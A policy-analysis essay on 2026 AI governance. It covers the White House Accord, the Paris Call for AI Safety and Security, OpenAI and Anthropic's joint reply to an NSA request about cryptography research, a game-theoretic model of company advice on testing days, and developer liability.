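The Accord sets no limit on the pace of development, although Amodei had called for one 17 days earlier. Zuckerberg thinks each developer should set its own pace, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, and the Accord makes every company responsible for its own technology. Whoever drafted the Accord was not necessarily responsible for these terms, since Trump also opposed a slowdown, and a text that six rivals had to accept within days was unlikely to contain much that any of them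 disliked. Even so, Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders came to the lunch but did not sign.

The Accord allows for a stronger version, saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them, it could also decide who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

### The Paris Call

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

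The call covers more than the Accord. According to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), developers are to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, support independent evaluation, and build ways to shut models down. The signatories also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard form and to share warnings about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control.

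Stanciuc reports that the call asks for outside testing only "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, it could decline 50 days of testing, or any testing at all, without breaking its promise. A signatory could also withhold warnings without breaking its promise to share them, unless the signatories agree on which incidents are serious and how quickly they must report them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

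The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the video call on which leaders discussed the text, but the United States did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made promises to six foreign governments without their own government's endorsement. The six governments can regulate what the companies sell in their markets, but they have little power over what happens inside a laboratory in California. If the US government told a company to keep an incident secret, the company would probably obey.

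Among American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call, Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, have therefore made no promise under the call to warn anyone about their models. China, the only other country whose developers are close to the frontier, is also absent, so the signatories could not count on a warning from Beijing either.

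Britain and Japan took part in the talks without signing, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the EU had no official representative. Britain had also refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which it thought lacked practical clarity. The United States refused too, but Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive regulation. About 60 countries signed the statement, which Olson describes as vague in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*.

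The 2026 call is more specific, and a tenth as many governments support it. Stronger terms usually attract less support, which may explain the difference, but far fewer governments took part in the 2026 talks, and others can still join. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would bring the subject before both the US and Chinese governments.

### Two rivals answer one government

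While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the autumn of 2026, the US National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend this research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement that they had told the government promptly and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

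A joint answer helps both companies. If the government had approached them separately, each might have feared that the other would carry on and gain a lead, or agree to pause and look more responsible. Publishing the same position removed much of that pressure. They didn't need a common negotiator because the statement mostly describes steps each company could take alone. A joint promise to stop the research would have needed much more authority and some way for each company to check on the other.

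The statement mentions only the American government, although the weaknesses affect people everywhere. Both companies had promised in Paris 26 days earlier to share warnings about serious incidents. A flaw in mathematics may not count as an incident, and the companies may have told other governments privately. Still, they worked out with their home government what to tell the rest of the world about a sensitive discovery.

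### Knowledge and self-interest

The cryptography case supports the argument that companies must take part in the negotiations, because officials learned about the weaknesses from the companies that found them. Negotiators who have never seen an unreleased model could easily set a limit that is useless or impossible to meet.

Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, accepts that the US government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical and biological defence. The government knows more than a developer about who might misuse a model, though the developer may know best what the model can do.

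The objection to giving companies part of the negotiation is that they would be writing their own limits, and large companies might write limits that favor them over smaller rivals. In August 2026 the leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss rules for frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Bessent has warned Congress that "regulatory capture" by large developers would stop innovation.

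The earlier model of testing days, from 0 to 100, can show when each argument is stronger. In this version, the companies know the right number of days but prefer a lower one, and the government does not know the right number.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that biased advisers can credibly give only rough advice, which limits what the government can learn by asking the companies. If the companies want 20 days fewer than the right number, they can credibly say at most whether that number is above or below 90. The government then sets 95 days if it is above and 45 if it is below. When the right number is exactly 90, the companies want 70, which is equally far from 95 and 45. They therefore prefer 95 when the right number is higher than 90 and 45 when it is lower, so they have no reason to lie. If their bias is 25 days or more, the government learns nothing by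 asking.

| Who sets the number of days | Loss if the companies want 20 days too few | Loss if they want 40 days too few |
|---|---|---|
| The government, without advice | 833 | 833 |
| The government, after asking the companies | 608 | 833 |
| The companies | 400 | 1,600 |
| The companies, above the best floor the government can set | 293 | 747 |

Letting the companies write the limit is better than only asking their advice if the bias is the smaller one, but almost twice as bad as ignoring them if it is the larger one. In both cases, the best of these options is for the government to set a floor and let the companies choose a limit above it.

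Independent knowledge would help even more. If a public testing institute could tell the government only whether the right number of days was below or above 50, the government could set 25 or 75 days accordingly and reduce its loss to 208 without advice from the companies. The institute would still need access to their models, so the companies would keep some influence over what it learned, but a government can require access more easily than honest advice.

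### "Then they should slow down"

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI asked the US government to lead work on international technical standards for AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for these to include standards for AI that improves itself. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* explains that national AI safety institutes and other technical bodies would agree on common measurements, severity levels for incidents and thresholds for reporting them. They could build on existing networks that include Britain, Japan, India and France.

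This is a version of the fourth arrangement, in which governments authorise experts to settle technical terms. But the standards would not automatically lead to licences, compulsory reviews or approval before release. Even if the institutes agreed on how to tell whether a model needs 50 days of testing, no developer would have to do that testing. Common measurements are a sensible first step, since governments can hardly enforce a limit that they measure differently, but they are also the step that burdens developers least.

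Bessent has resisted calls for the government to take responsibility. By 17 September he was saying that AI companies could "stop any time", according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). On 3 October, when an interviewer asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). He was answering the industry's calls in general, not OpenAI's proposal.

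Bessent is right that no law stops a company from slowing down, and it is fair to ask why an executive who warns of disaster keeps racing ahead. But a company that slows down alone cannot slow its rivals. Bessent said in the same interview that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese", so he would presumably not want every American developer to take his advice.

Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold developers liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He accused them of seeking an exemption, although Amodei's essay had asked for something different, a waiver covering safety discussions between companies.

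Liability could work in principle. In the earlier race between two developers, a penalty of more than 3 for rushing was enough to make both test. Suppose rushing adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 in damage. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would face an expected cost of 20 and would choose to test. But a developer worth only 100 can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is 2 and it still does better by rushing. Liability therefore works best for harms that a company could pay for. For larger harms, a government would need a rule that applies before the model is released.
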